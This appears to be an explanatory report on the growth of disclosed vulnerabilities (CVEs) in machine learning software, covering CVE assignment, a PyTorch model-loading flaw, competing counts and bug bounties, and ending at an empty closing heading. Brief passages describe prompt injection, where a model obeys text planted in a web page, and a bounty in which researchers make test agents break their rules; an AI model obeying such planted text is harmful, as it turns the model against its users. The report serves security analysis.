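# Growth in disclosed vulnerabilities in machine learning software and tooling

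## How does a flaw in machine learning software become a public record?

A software vulnerability is an error in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private files or run commands on someone else's computer. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has kept a public list of such errors. Each one gets an identifier so that vendors, researchers and system administrators know they are discussing the same flaw. People use "CVE" for both the list and a single entry on it. A growing number of entries concern software that developers use to build, serve and connect AI models.

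That software comes in layers. At the bottom, GPU drivers such as Nvidia's pass work from the operating system to the chips that run models. Training frameworks supply the mathematical operations and the code for saving and loading a model; PyTorch and TensorFlow are the best known. MLflow tracks experiments and stores the resulting models. A model server, such as vLLM or Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, then holds a finished model in memory and answers requests over a network. (An unrelated programming language for GPUs is also called Triton, so counting flaws by keyword can confuse the two.) Developers build products around language models with tools such as LangChain, a code library, and Langflow, a visual editor. The newest layer is the MCP server, a program that gives a model access to tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. GitHub's MCP server, for example, lets a model read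 and edit code repositories. Nearly all of this is ordinary code that parses files and listens for network connections, and its flaws are mostly the same kinds found in other software.

### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker can read, alter or shut down something that should be out of reach. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". This part matters for AI software because a developer's own statement of what is safe helps decide whether a flaw exists.

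CVE-2025-32434 is a flaw in how PyTorch loads models. PyTorch traditionally saves a model with pickle, a Python module. The resulting file works like a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, and an instruction can name almost any function for Python to import and call. An attacker can therefore hide a command in the file that runs when a victim loads the model. This kind of flaw is called unsafe deserialization. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki called pickle "inherently unsafe" for this reason and cited a ByteDance intern who had attacked the company's training runs by planting such code in saved models.

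PyTorch's developers had a remedy, an option named `weights_only`. With the option on, a restricted reader imports nothing and calls only functions on an approved list, the ones needed to rebuild plain arrays of numbers. PyTorch's *Security Policy* describes models as programs and warns users never to load an untrusted file with the option off. The developers do not accept the resulting harm as a PyTorch vulnerability, but they describe loading with the option on as secure to their knowledge. Under this policy, a hidden command that runs during loading is a PyTorch vulnerability only if the option was on; otherwise, it is the user's mistake. The researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that such a command could run even with the option on.

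The boundary also affects how many CVEs an error produces. If several products contain the same vulnerable code, they share one CVE. If a library can be used safely but several products use it unsafely, each product gets its own. Careless use of pickle can therefore produce many CVEs across AI software, while the broken safe mode in PyTorch produced one. The model server vLLM had both problems. Its developers fixed an unsafe loading flaw by turning on `weights_only`, but had to issue a second advisory. *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*, from the security vendor Corgea, records that the fix did not work with older versions of PyTorch. Corgea lists the second advisory under vLLM's own identifier, CVE-2025-24357.

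### From report to record

The process begins with a report, usually private so that the developers can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. PyTorch's developers take reports through a form on GitHub, the site that hosts their code. Other projects use email or a bug bounty, a program that pays outside researchers for valid reports. Huntr was the main bounty program for open-source AI software.

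The developers and a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) then decide whether the report describes a real vulnerability. A CNA is an organisation authorised to assign identifiers and publish records within an agreed scope. Many are software vendors, and others are research groups or bug-bounty firms. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA should reject reports of behaviour with no security impact but should usually accept reports of insecure default settings. It should give separate identifiers to flaws that developers can fix independently. If it cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier anyway, which makes the list slightly more inclusive.

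The CNA whose scope best fits the flaw has the first right to assign a CVE ID. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must judge the case itself and, if it finds a vulnerability, direct another CNA to act. Many small projects have no CNA of their own, so MITRE, the non-profit that runs the program, serves as their CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers requests from the supplier but will accept one from the discoverer if the supplier is unwilling or can't be reached.

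In the PyTorch case the CNA was GitHub. A copy of the full record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows that GitHub reserved the identifier on 8 April 2025. PyTorch's developers published their advisory on 17 April, according to GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025), and GitHub published the CVE record at 15:48 UTC the next day. This was well within the current limit, which gives a CNA 72 hours to publish the record after disclosing an identifier.

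The advisory text in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists 2.6.0 as the fixed version. PyTorch (2025) had announced that version on 29 January, 79 days before the CVE record appeared. The announcement described turning `weights_only` on by default as a security improvement but did not warn that the option was broken in earlier versions. A cautious user who had already turned it on and stayed with version 2.5.1 therefore had no reason to upgrade quickly.

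A CVE record can be short. It must identify at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw, give its type or cause where the CNA can determine it, and link to an existing public source. The entry for CVE-2025-32434 has a three-sentence description, and GitHub supplied only one link, to the advisory. The advisory is only a few lines long and does not describe Zhou's technique.

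### What NIST adds

MITRE maintains the CVE list, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a separate database, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in every CVE record and adds analysis to some of them. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, new records typically reach the NVD within an hour. CVE-2025-32434 took 27 minutes. For each record NIST analyzes, an analyst reads the linked sources, classifies the flaw, scores it if it needs a score, and lists the affected products in a form that scanning tools can match against a company's systems. A second analyst checks the work.

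The classification uses the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of error that cause vulnerabilities. Each CVE identifies a single flaw, so many CVEs can share one CWE type. The PyTorch flaw belongs to CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", a label GitHub had already supplied.

The severity rating comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or more is critical. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attack can come over a network and whether it needs a victim's help, and each answer has a numerical weight. For CVE-2025-32434 NIST chose the worst answer on everything except scope, where it judged that the harm would not spread to components under separate security control. In version 3.1 of the system the arithmetic is:

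- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9
- Impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.9
- Score: the unrounded sum, 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

GitHub, using the newer version 4.0, had scored the flaw at 9.3. Both scores are critical, but they are somewhat less precise than they look. In January 2026 PyTorch's developers disclosed another flaw in the same restricted mode. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes how a malicious file can use it to corrupt memory and perhaps run code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) gives it a score of 8.8, which is high rather than critical. That score is based on the same answers NIST gave for the earlier flaw, except that this time the scorer judged that the attack needs a victim's participation. This changes the last 0.85 in the first line to 0.62, which accounts for the whole difference. Yet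 both attacks require somebody to load the attacker's file, and it is hard to see why that should count as participation in only one case.

CVSS also does not measure how likely an attack is. GCVE's copy of the record also includes an estimate of that likelihood from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. In June 2026, the estimate was about a 0.4% chance that someone would exploit CVE-2025-32434 within 30 days.

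NIST previously aimed to analyse every CVE, but from early 2024 it built up a backlog that it could not clear. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would prioritise three groups: flaws that CISA lists as already under attack, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in certain critical software. Other CVEs still appear in the NVD, but NIST does not analyse them immediately. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where a CNA has supplied one. Comparisons of the severity of AI-software vulnerabilities before and after that date therefore partly reflect a change in who assigned the scores.

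More changes may follow. The CVE Program nearly lost its government funding in 2025 (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*), and CISA has since proposed reforms to the program's governance and the quality of its records. DiMolfetta (2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*) reported a plan to write the agency's role into law. In August, NIST asked the public how it should modernise the NVD (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*).

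### Flaws in AI software, flaws in models, and flaws that AI finds

CVE-2025-32434 is an AI-software vulnerability, an error in PyTorch's code that was fixed by changing the code. A model flaw is an unwanted behaviour that comes from the trained weights. For example, a model summarising a web page may follow a sentence planted there by an attacker as though the user had written it. This is called prompt injection, and it can happen even when the surrounding software works as its developers intended. PyTorch's developers list it among the risks that users must guard against themselves. A model flaw and a software vulnerability can also occur together, as when an agent tool runs whatever commands a model produces without checking them. The missing check is a flaw in the tool. Whether model flaws should have their own CVEs is disputed, though under the program's rules CNAs already may not decide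 whether to assign a CVE based on the type of technology alone.

An AI-discovered vulnerability is a flaw that someone found with the help of an AI system, in any kind of software. In 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find CVE-2025-37899, a memory error in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. Linux is not AI software, so the flaw does not belong in a count of AI-software vulnerabilities. Press coverage tends to conflate AI-discovered vulnerabilities with vulnerabilities in AI software. O'Flaherty, for example, reports more than 67,000 CVEs by mid-September 2026 and attributes the volume to AI-assisted research, but the figure covers software of every kind. AI discoveries are also hard to identify from CVE records, because CNAs may not credit people or tools in the description and the credits field is optional.

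### What a count of CVEs measures

A CVE count includes only the flaws that someone found, reported and had recorded, and nobody knows how many flaws exist in total. A popular project covered by a bug bounty may collect dozens of CVEs, while a project that no one examines will have none, however bad its code is.

Counts of advisories are even less exact. CVE-2025-32434 also has three identifiers in other databases. Corgea lists 45 advisories for PyTorch's package, including one marked as withdrawn, for a supposed deserialization flaw, and two for the same CVE from 2024.

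A flaw can go undisclosed for years after developers introduce it. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 890 vulnerabilities in the packages that 52 open-source language models depend on, many of them general-purpose Python packages. Half had gone undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages at large. A jump in one year's CVEs may therefore reflect code that developers wrote four or five years earlier.

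The exact figure is uncertain. Liu and colleagues date each flaw from the release of the first affected version, which records often identify inaccurately. The entry for CVE-2025-32434 covers every version below 2.6.0, which OSV expands into a list going back to 1.0.0, although PyTorch did not have the `weights_only` option until version 1.13. Such errors make flaws look older than they are. A bias in the other direction is probably larger, because the study could include only flaws that were known when the data were collected.

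## How fast have the counts grown, and what do they include?

People who count CVEs in AI software disagree widely about which ones to include. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues published the longest yearly series in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. They counted 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025.

| Year | All CVEs | AI-related CVEs | AI share of all CVEs | Yearly growth in AI-related CVEs |
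|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18,672 | 178 | 0.95% | – |
| 2019 | 19,200 | 201 | 1.05% | 13% |
| 2020 | 19,776 | 194 | 0.98% | −3% |
| 2021 | 22,304 | 539 | 2.42% | 178% |
| 2022 | 26,491 | 569 | 2.15% | 6% |
| 2023 | 29,357 | 692 | 2.36% | 22% |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 1,583 | 3.87% | 129% |
| 2025 | 48,164 | 2,130 | 4.42% | 35% |

The count starts with a keyword search of the CVE list. A language model then classifies each match as AI-related or not, assigns a confidence score and sorts it into one or more of eight categories. This second step can remove false matches, but the count misses any flaw whose description contains none of the keywords. Girnus and colleagues do not give the keywords, the confidence threshold or an error rate, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

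AI-related CVEs nearly tripled in 2021, while the total for all software rose by 13%. The jump came largely from Google's audits of its TensorFlow framework. Although Girnus and colleagues call this spike artificial and describe 2022 as a return to normal, the number of AI-related CVEs did not fall that year. Their share of all CVEs fell because CVEs in general grew faster. Girnus and colleagues also credit Google's audits for the prominence of framework flaws through 2023, so the 2022 count probably includes some of the audits' findings. That makes 2022 a rather high starting point, so growth measured from it is a little low.

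### The growth rate

From 2022 to 2025, AI-related CVEs grew about twice as much as CVEs in general:

- AI-related CVEs: 2,130 ÷ 569 ≈ 3.74
- All CVEs: 48,164 ÷ 26,491 ≈ 1.82
- AI-related CVEs in 2025 if they had grown at the general rate: 569 × 1.82 ≈ 1,035

The actual figure was about 1,095 higher, so general growth doesn't account for a little over half of the AI-related CVEs of 2025. The general growth rate is an uncertain baseline, however. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from an AI research group, Linux's developers gained the authority to assign CVEs in February 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes. That raised the total for all software in 2024 and 2025, and perhaps the AI count too, since Linux contains GPU drivers.

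Spread evenly over three years, 3.74-fold growth is about 55% a year (the cube root of 3.74 is 1.55). The annual rate depends heavily on the starting year:

| Starting year | Annual growth to 2025, AI-related CVEs | Annual growth to 2025, all CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 41% | 21% |
| 2022 | 55% | 22% |
| 2023 | 75% | 28% |
| 2024 | 35% | 18% |

AI-related CVEs grew two to three times as fast as the total, whichever of these years is the starting point. The rates vary so much because the AI count rose by 891 in 2024, compared with 547 in 2025. Girnus and colleagues' own figures show growth slowing from 129% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The AI share of all CVEs rose by about half a percentage point in 2025, after rising by one and a half the year before. This is hard to reconcile with their description of 2025 as a "sustained acceleration".

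### What the total includes

Half of the total consists of flaws in GPU software and hardware.

| Category | CVEs, 2018–2025 | Share of the 6,086 | Change from 2024 to 2025 | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% | +21.6% | 18% |
| Machine learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | +52.2% | 32.9% |
| LLM tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% | +80.4% (419 to 756) | 45.1% |
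| AI model security | 876 | 14.4% | +76.1% | 40.3% |
| AI data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% | −11.4% | 27% |
| Agentic AI | 363 | 6.0% | +255.4% (74 to 263) | 40.5% |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 1.9% | +100% (26 to 52) | 46.5% |
| MCP servers | 102 | 1.7% | 0 to 95 | 38.2% |

The first category covers flaws in Nvidia's drivers, its CUDA libraries for running general computations on GPUs, and its DGX computers for AI work. Most are memory errors that let an attacker gain extra privileges or break out of a container, the isolated environment a program runs in. Whether they belong in the count is debatable. AI models depend on GPU drivers, but so do games and graphics programs, and these flaws already dominated the series from 2018 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

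Leaving out GPU-related CVEs makes the recent growth look faster. The growth rates and forecasts that Girnus and colleagues give imply about 750 of them in 2024 and 910 in 2025. Without these, the number of AI-related CVEs rose from about 835 to about 1,220, an increase of 46%, compared with 35% when they are included.

The categories overlap, so subtracting from the total works for only one category at a time. The model attached 8,204 category tags to the 6,086 CVEs. A flaw in an MCP server, for example, might count under MCP servers, agentic AI and LLM tools. Subtracting the GPU category leaves 2,959 CVEs, but subtracting a second category as well would remove some CVEs twice. Adding up the categories' increases would also count some CVEs more than once. In 2025, LLM tools, agentic AI, the supply chain and MCP servers together gained 647 tags, while the whole series grew by 547 CVEs.

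LLM tools, such as Langflow and vLLM, had the largest absolute increase of those four categories. The growth in MCP server CVEs is more striking, but 95 CVEs is still under 5% of the 2025 total. The MCP figures also reveal a small error in the data. The category has 102 CVEs, with 95 from 2025 and none from 2024. The remaining seven cannot be MCP flaws from earlier years, because Anthropic introduced the protocol only in November 2024. Either the model misclassified them or they are from January 2026 and were counted in the wrong total.

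TrendAI's data lists a CWE type, which identifies the kind of error, for only 664 of the 6,086 CVEs (11%). The most common, with 62 cases, is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code in another user's browser. Code injection follows with 45, unsafe deserialization with 38 and operating-system command injection with 35. All four are familiar from other software, but their order could easily change if more records were classified.

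Girnus and colleagues also suspect that Western databases miss flaws in Chinese AI software. Their evidence is that the Chinese company Tencent accounts for eight of 35 AI-related reports to Trend Micro's bug bounty. This is weak support, because TrendAI was itself searching Tencent's code. *Introducing ÆSIR* lists ten CVEs in Tencent software that TrendAI found with its AI-assisted system for finding flaws.

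### Severity

Girnus and colleagues use version 3 CVSS scores, which only 3,257 of the 6,086 CVEs (53.5%) have. Of these, 360 are critical, 1,233 high, 1,397 medium and 267 low. High and critical CVEs together make up 48.9% of the scored CVEs and 26.2% of all 6,086, though Girnus and colleagues at one point mistakenly give 26.2% as the share of scored CVEs. TrendAI's promotional page *AI Raises the Stakes. Win the VulnOps Game* gives 48.9% as the share of AI CVEs without mentioning the unscored ones. The true share of high and critical CVEs could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the unscored CVEs belong in those categories, to 73%, if all of them do.

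Many recent CVEs lack scores too. At least a quarter of the AI-related CVEs from 2024 and 2025 have no score in TrendAI's data, compared with only about 6% of all CVEs from those years in Epoch AI's data. The TrendAI estimate comes from the older CVEs. Only 2,373 of the AI-related CVEs date from before 2024, and at least 468 of those have scores, since the yearly figures list them as high or critical. That leaves at most 1,905 unscored CVEs from before 2024, so at least 924 of the 2,829 unscored CVEs are from 2024 and 2025.

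This may be partly because Epoch AI also accepts version 4.0 scores. GitHub gave the PyTorch flaw CVE-2025-32434 a version 4.0 score. If NIST had not added a version 3.1 score, a count like TrendAI's would have treated this critical flaw as unscored.

High and critical AI-related CVEs rose 32%, from 484 in 2024 to 641 in 2025. AI-related CVEs as a whole grew slightly faster, so the high and critical share stayed at about 30%. High-severity CVEs rose from 343 to 517, while critical ones fell from 141 to 124. Girnus and colleagues attribute the longer rise, from 20 high and critical CVEs in 2020, partly to "genuinely more dangerous vulnerabilities", but their figures for the last two years do not show this. The early figures are no better as evidence, because only 24 of the 573 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2020 are rated high or critical, probably more because scores are missing than because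 the software was safe.

The same gap affects the comparison between categories. The paper concludes that newer kinds of AI software have more severe flaws than GPU software does. But every category's percentage is below the 48.9% for scored CVEs overall, which suggests that the percentages were calculated from all CVEs in each category, including those without scores. GPU software's 18% may therefore be low simply because many of its CVEs have no score.

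### Why other counts differ

TrendAI has also published a count half as large. *Introducing ÆSIR* uses a set of 2,986 AI-related CVEs, also checked by language models, with around 300 in 2023, over 450 in 2024 and over 1,000 in 2025. TrendAI describes the rise from 2024 to 2025 as 70%, though the rounded figures look more like a doubling. Removing GPU software from the larger count would leave 2,959 CVEs, close to the smaller set's total. But about 835 of those would be from 2024, compared with over 450 in the smaller set, so the two sets must also differ in some other way.

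*Patch, track, repeat*, from the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, gives a much narrower count. It covers CVE records that contain any of 24 names and phrases, including PyTorch, Ollama, ChatGPT and "prompt injection". The search found 168 AI-related CVEs in 2024 and 330 in 2025, less than a sixth of TrendAI's figure for that year. The list has no terms for GPU drivers or Langflow, so a flaw in Langflow counts only if its description contains another listed term.

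The narrower counts grew faster. From 2024 to 2025, the Talos count rose by 96%, TrendAI's smaller set by at least 70% and its larger set by 35%. This is consistent with the category figures, in which the count for LLM tools grew much faster than the count for GPU software. Under all three definitions, the count grew faster than CVEs in general, which rose by 18%.

A count of AI-related CVEs may also include more than flaws in AI software. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025, with one agent proposing a label and another criticising it. The system identified about 1.57% as relevant to AI, or roughly 2,000 CVEs. Over the same five years, TrendAI's share was 3.3%. Maugeri then split the AI-relevant CVEs into two groups:

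- Traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain made up about 1.05% of all CVEs, or some 1,340.
- Vulnerabilities involving adversarial AI, meaning attacks aimed at the machine learning itself, made up about 0.52%, or some 670.

Perhaps a third of the AI-relevant CVEs involve attacks on models, although CVE descriptions are often too short to show reliably which ones do. Maugeri recommends that future studies also use the full advisories.

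Other companies count by vendor or by type of product. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* covers more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors. The security company Kaspersky counts flaws in language models, AI tools and plugins, and reports by far the steepest rise. It counted 935 in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the fourth quarter of 2025 (*The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold*, 2026). The total number of CVEs grew 1.6-fold between those quarters, according to Epoch AI's monthly figures.

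A tenfold rise to 935 implies a starting figure of about 93. TrendAI's count for 2025 averaged about 530 a quarter, so Kaspersky must have been counting a much smaller set of products. But Kaspersky uses a broader set of sources. Its database combines the CVE list with GitHub's advisories and BDU, a Russian database (*Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026*, 2026), so some of the 935 may have no CVE.

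The number of critical flaws in Kaspersky's count rose less steeply than the total, reaching 119, almost five times the figure at the end of 2025. The critical share therefore fell from roughly 26% to 13%.

A single product can account for much of such a rise. OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, had more than 200 CVEs in the second quarter according to Kaspersky, equivalent to over a fifth of the 935. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reports 452 AI-related CVEs in the first half of 2026. Adding "openclaw" to the keywords found another 536, more than doubling the total. The author is now considering whether to stop publishing the count.

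### The forecast for 2026

Girnus and colleagues forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related CVEs for 2026, an increase of 31% to 69%. Only the upper figure appears on TrendAI's promotional page. The researchers expected the fastest growth in MCP servers, with 180 to 280 CVEs, and suggested that AI-related CVEs could exceed 5% of the total for all software.

The 2026 counts from Kaspersky and Talos both suggest that this forecast, which works out at 700 to 900 CVEs a quarter, was too low, though they test it only indirectly because they use other definitions. Kaspersky's narrower set of products had 935 CVEs in the second quarter alone. Cisco Talos' *The Q1 vulnerability pulse* (2026) gives 121 AI-related CVEs for the first quarter, which leaves about 331 for the second, even without OpenClaw. That is as many as the Talos author found in all of 2025.

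The prediction about the share has to be judged separately, because CVEs in general have also surged. Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to about 106,000 CVEs from January to November 2026, compared with 47,800 in all of 2025. Kaspersky recorded 2.9 times as many vulnerabilities of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026).

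With a total this large, the two parts of the TrendAI forecast are no longer consistent. Even 3,600 AI-related CVEs would be at most 3.4% of the total, a smaller share than in 2025. A 5% share would require about 5,300, and matching the 2025 share would require about 4,700. The Talos count suggests that the AI share was still rising in the first half of the year, from about 0.7% of all CVEs in 2025 to 1.3%. But neither the Talos count nor Kaspersky's 935 covers the months after June, when two-thirds of the year's CVEs through November were published.

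## Does the growth mean worse software or more searching?

A rise in CVEs can mean that code has become worse, that more people are looking for flaws, that organisations are recording flaws they once left out, or that there is more code. MCP servers, for example, had no CVEs in 2024 because hardly any existed. None of the published counts divides the number of flaws by the amount of AI software in use, so the evidence about code quality is indirect.

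### Paid searching: huntr

Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 as a bug bounty for open-source software in general. By 2022 it was the fifth-largest CNA in the world, according to Protect AI, a company that sells security products for machine learning. Protect AI bought huntr in August 2023 and limited it to AI software. The first contest offered $50,000 and focused on Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running models.

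The CVEs moved with the money. The website RadicalNotion.AI has tallied huntr's output before and after the change, in *What is the @huntrdev CNA?*, and *What is the @huntr_ai CNA?*:

| | General program (from 2021) | AI program (from 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs published | 1,582 | 758 |
| Rated high or critical | 51% | 69% |
| Average CVSS score | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Most frequent products | Vim, Fedora, Pimcore | Lunary, LoLLMs WebUI, AnythingLLM |

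Huntr's general program has published nothing for at least two years. Its most frequent subject was the text editor Vim, which presumably still had vulnerabilities after huntr stopped paying people to examine it. Likewise, hundreds of new CVEs in AI tools after August 2023 do not show that those tools had just become worse.

Huntr probably explains a good part of the 891-CVE increase in TrendAI's count of AI-related CVEs in 2024, but not all of it. RadicalNotion.AI's tally of 758 AI CVEs from huntr has no yearly breakdown, so it sets only an upper limit on huntr's contribution. Even if all 758 came from 2024, at least 133 of the additional CVEs would have another source. General growth in CVEs would have added about 270 AI-related ones that year, which leaves about 620 to explain. Huntr could have supplied all of those only if more than four-fifths of its AI CVEs came from 2024.

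Palo Alto Networks, a security company, acquired huntr in July 2025. On 30 June 2026 huntr stopped accepting reports on open-source AI software. Huntr said a major reason was to relieve maintainers of checking reports. Its *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* also cited duplicate reports, arguments over CVSS scores and months of waiting. Researchers now compete to make test agents break their rules, in environments where huntr can judge success automatically. Many of their findings will probably be model flaws rather than AI-software vulnerabilities. Huntr still takes ordinary reports only for flaws in model file formats.

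Huntr's closure interrupts the data series. Huntr said it would keep private any open-source report it had not processed by 31 July, so some reported flaws may never be counted. It advised maintainers to move to services such as GitHub's advisories, which would shift later flaws to another CNA. Huntr's output had probably begun to shrink before the closure. GCVE's *CVE-2024-3502* shows 41 huntr records in a 180-day period ending around September 2026, compared with an average of about 174 per 180 days over the two years to June. A fall in AI CVEs after mid-2026 could therefore reflect the loss of huntr rather than better code.

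### Unfixed flaws in AI projects

The best evidence that AI software really is worse concerns repairs. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) covers 6,427 huntr reports on AI projects and other open-source software. Maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the AI flaws but 99.7% of the others. They also took longer to review reports on AI projects, 85.7 days on average. About 72% of the AI flaws were high (48.6%) or critical (23.6%) severity, compared with 24.6% of all flaws in the NVD in 2022.

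These preliminary results probably exaggerate the differences. The AI reports run from September 2023 to February 2025, and the others from September 2021 to September 2023. Maintainers therefore had at least 17 months to fix the other flaws, but perhaps only days to fix the newest AI ones. The older program's 99.7% fix rate also suggests that it may have published few reports before a fix was ready. Ayala and Garcia took only the 100 most recent reports from each AI project, so the projects that researchers searched most heavily count for less than they should.

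The severity comparison has a different problem because it measures paid reports against all known software flaws. Among huntr's own CVEs, the high and critical share rose from 51% in the general program to 69% in the AI program. That difference is real but much smaller than the one between 25% and 72%.

The errors were ordinary. The most common, at 11.3%, was path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Improper access control followed at 7.6%.

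Ayala and Garcia also found that 44.4% of the AI CVEs were missing from the NVD, and they partly blame NIST's backlog. This is puzzling, since NIST says it lists every submitted CVE, including those it does not analyse. Some of the missing CVEs may have been ones that huntr had reserved but not yet published.

### AI-assisted discovery

In 2026, AI systems began doing much more of the searching for vulnerabilities, in software of every kind. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI tracked high and critical CVEs from 21 established organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. They published about 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the announcement. Oracle alone patched 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding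 twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*. Epoch AI cautions that the jump may partly reflect greater interest in finding bugs, as well as better tools, but both would count as more searching.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review that also analysed more than 300,000 CVE records, tried to establish what had changed. By the end of October, 2026 had brought 89,749 new CVEs, compared with 39,638 over the same months of 2025. Records that name an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. This rise accounts for only about 4% of the increase in new CVEs, but that figure is a minimum because most records name no tool.

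The age of the flaws is more revealing, because finding a decade-old flaw is not evidence that software has recently got worse. Between July and October 2026, organisations reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. The age is known for most Linux kernel records but for only 2 to 3% of others, so this pattern may not hold for all software. Lbath and colleagues also found that CVEs issued by vendors and projects for their own software grew 2.8-fold, after growing by no more than 1.3-fold in any year since 2019. They could not determine how much of the rise is due to AI.

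AI may be used to find vulnerabilities much more often than the records suggest. Wordfence pays researchers to report vulnerabilities in WordPress software. Its paper *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) found that the share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% in spring 2026.

Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fitted a model that allows the growth rate to change to monthly CVE counts since 2017. The rate increased in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Only 24 of the 100 most prolific CNAs had sped up measurably in the latest 18 months. This is good evidence that AI tools did not start the general acceleration, but weak evidence about 2026, because the analysis came before the steepest part of the rise. Monthly CVEs first passed 9,000 in July and reached 17,004 in October,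 according to Epoch AI.

Findings also take time to become CVEs. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted only 126 published CVEs from the more than 23,000 findings of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software.

None of these studies isolates the effect of AI-assisted discovery within AI software. Such discovery probably played no large role before 2025, since the first reports of language models finding previously unknown flaws in real software date from around 2024. For 2026, the best clue is AI's share of all CVEs, which nearly doubled in the first half of the year in the Talos count. That share would have stayed level if AI tools had raised the numbers equally everywhere, so something increased the count for AI software in particular. It could have been worse code, a wave of new products or researchers' preference for AI targets.

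### Poor reports and a pilot for AI labs

More searching does not automatically produce more CVEs, because many reports are wrong. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By April the share had recovered to about 16%, and in October curl's maintainer described the reports as "high volume, high quality". *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and examines 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share of those reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated instructions or code for reproducing a bug, compared with 5.1% of those not generated by AI.

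Using AI to screen the reports did not work well in 2025. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge reports from the bug bounty platform HackerOne, and it accepted about 72% of the invalid ones. Newer models may do better.

Poor reports can lower a CVE count by taking up time that maintainers need for real flaws, but they can also raise it. The CVE Program's rules favour assigning an identifier when a CNA cannot decide, so a few poor reports probably get one. Participants at a forum the program held in July 2026 complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated flaws.

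The CVE Program has also designed a pilot in which frontier AI labs act as CNAs for flaws they discover in other organisations' products. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the terms but names no participants. The pilot initially lasts six months. A person must validate each finding, and the lab must provide reproducible evidence, check for duplicates and propose a fix where feasible. A lab may not assign a CVE to a flaw in a product whose supplier is itself a CNA. If the supplier is not a CNA, the lab must contact it first and may publish after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

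The pilot could raise the count for AI software in particular. Its terms encourage labs to test products that have no CNA of their own and areas where a bug bounty has ended. Many of the open-source AI tools that huntr covered probably fit both descriptions.

### Changes in record-keeping

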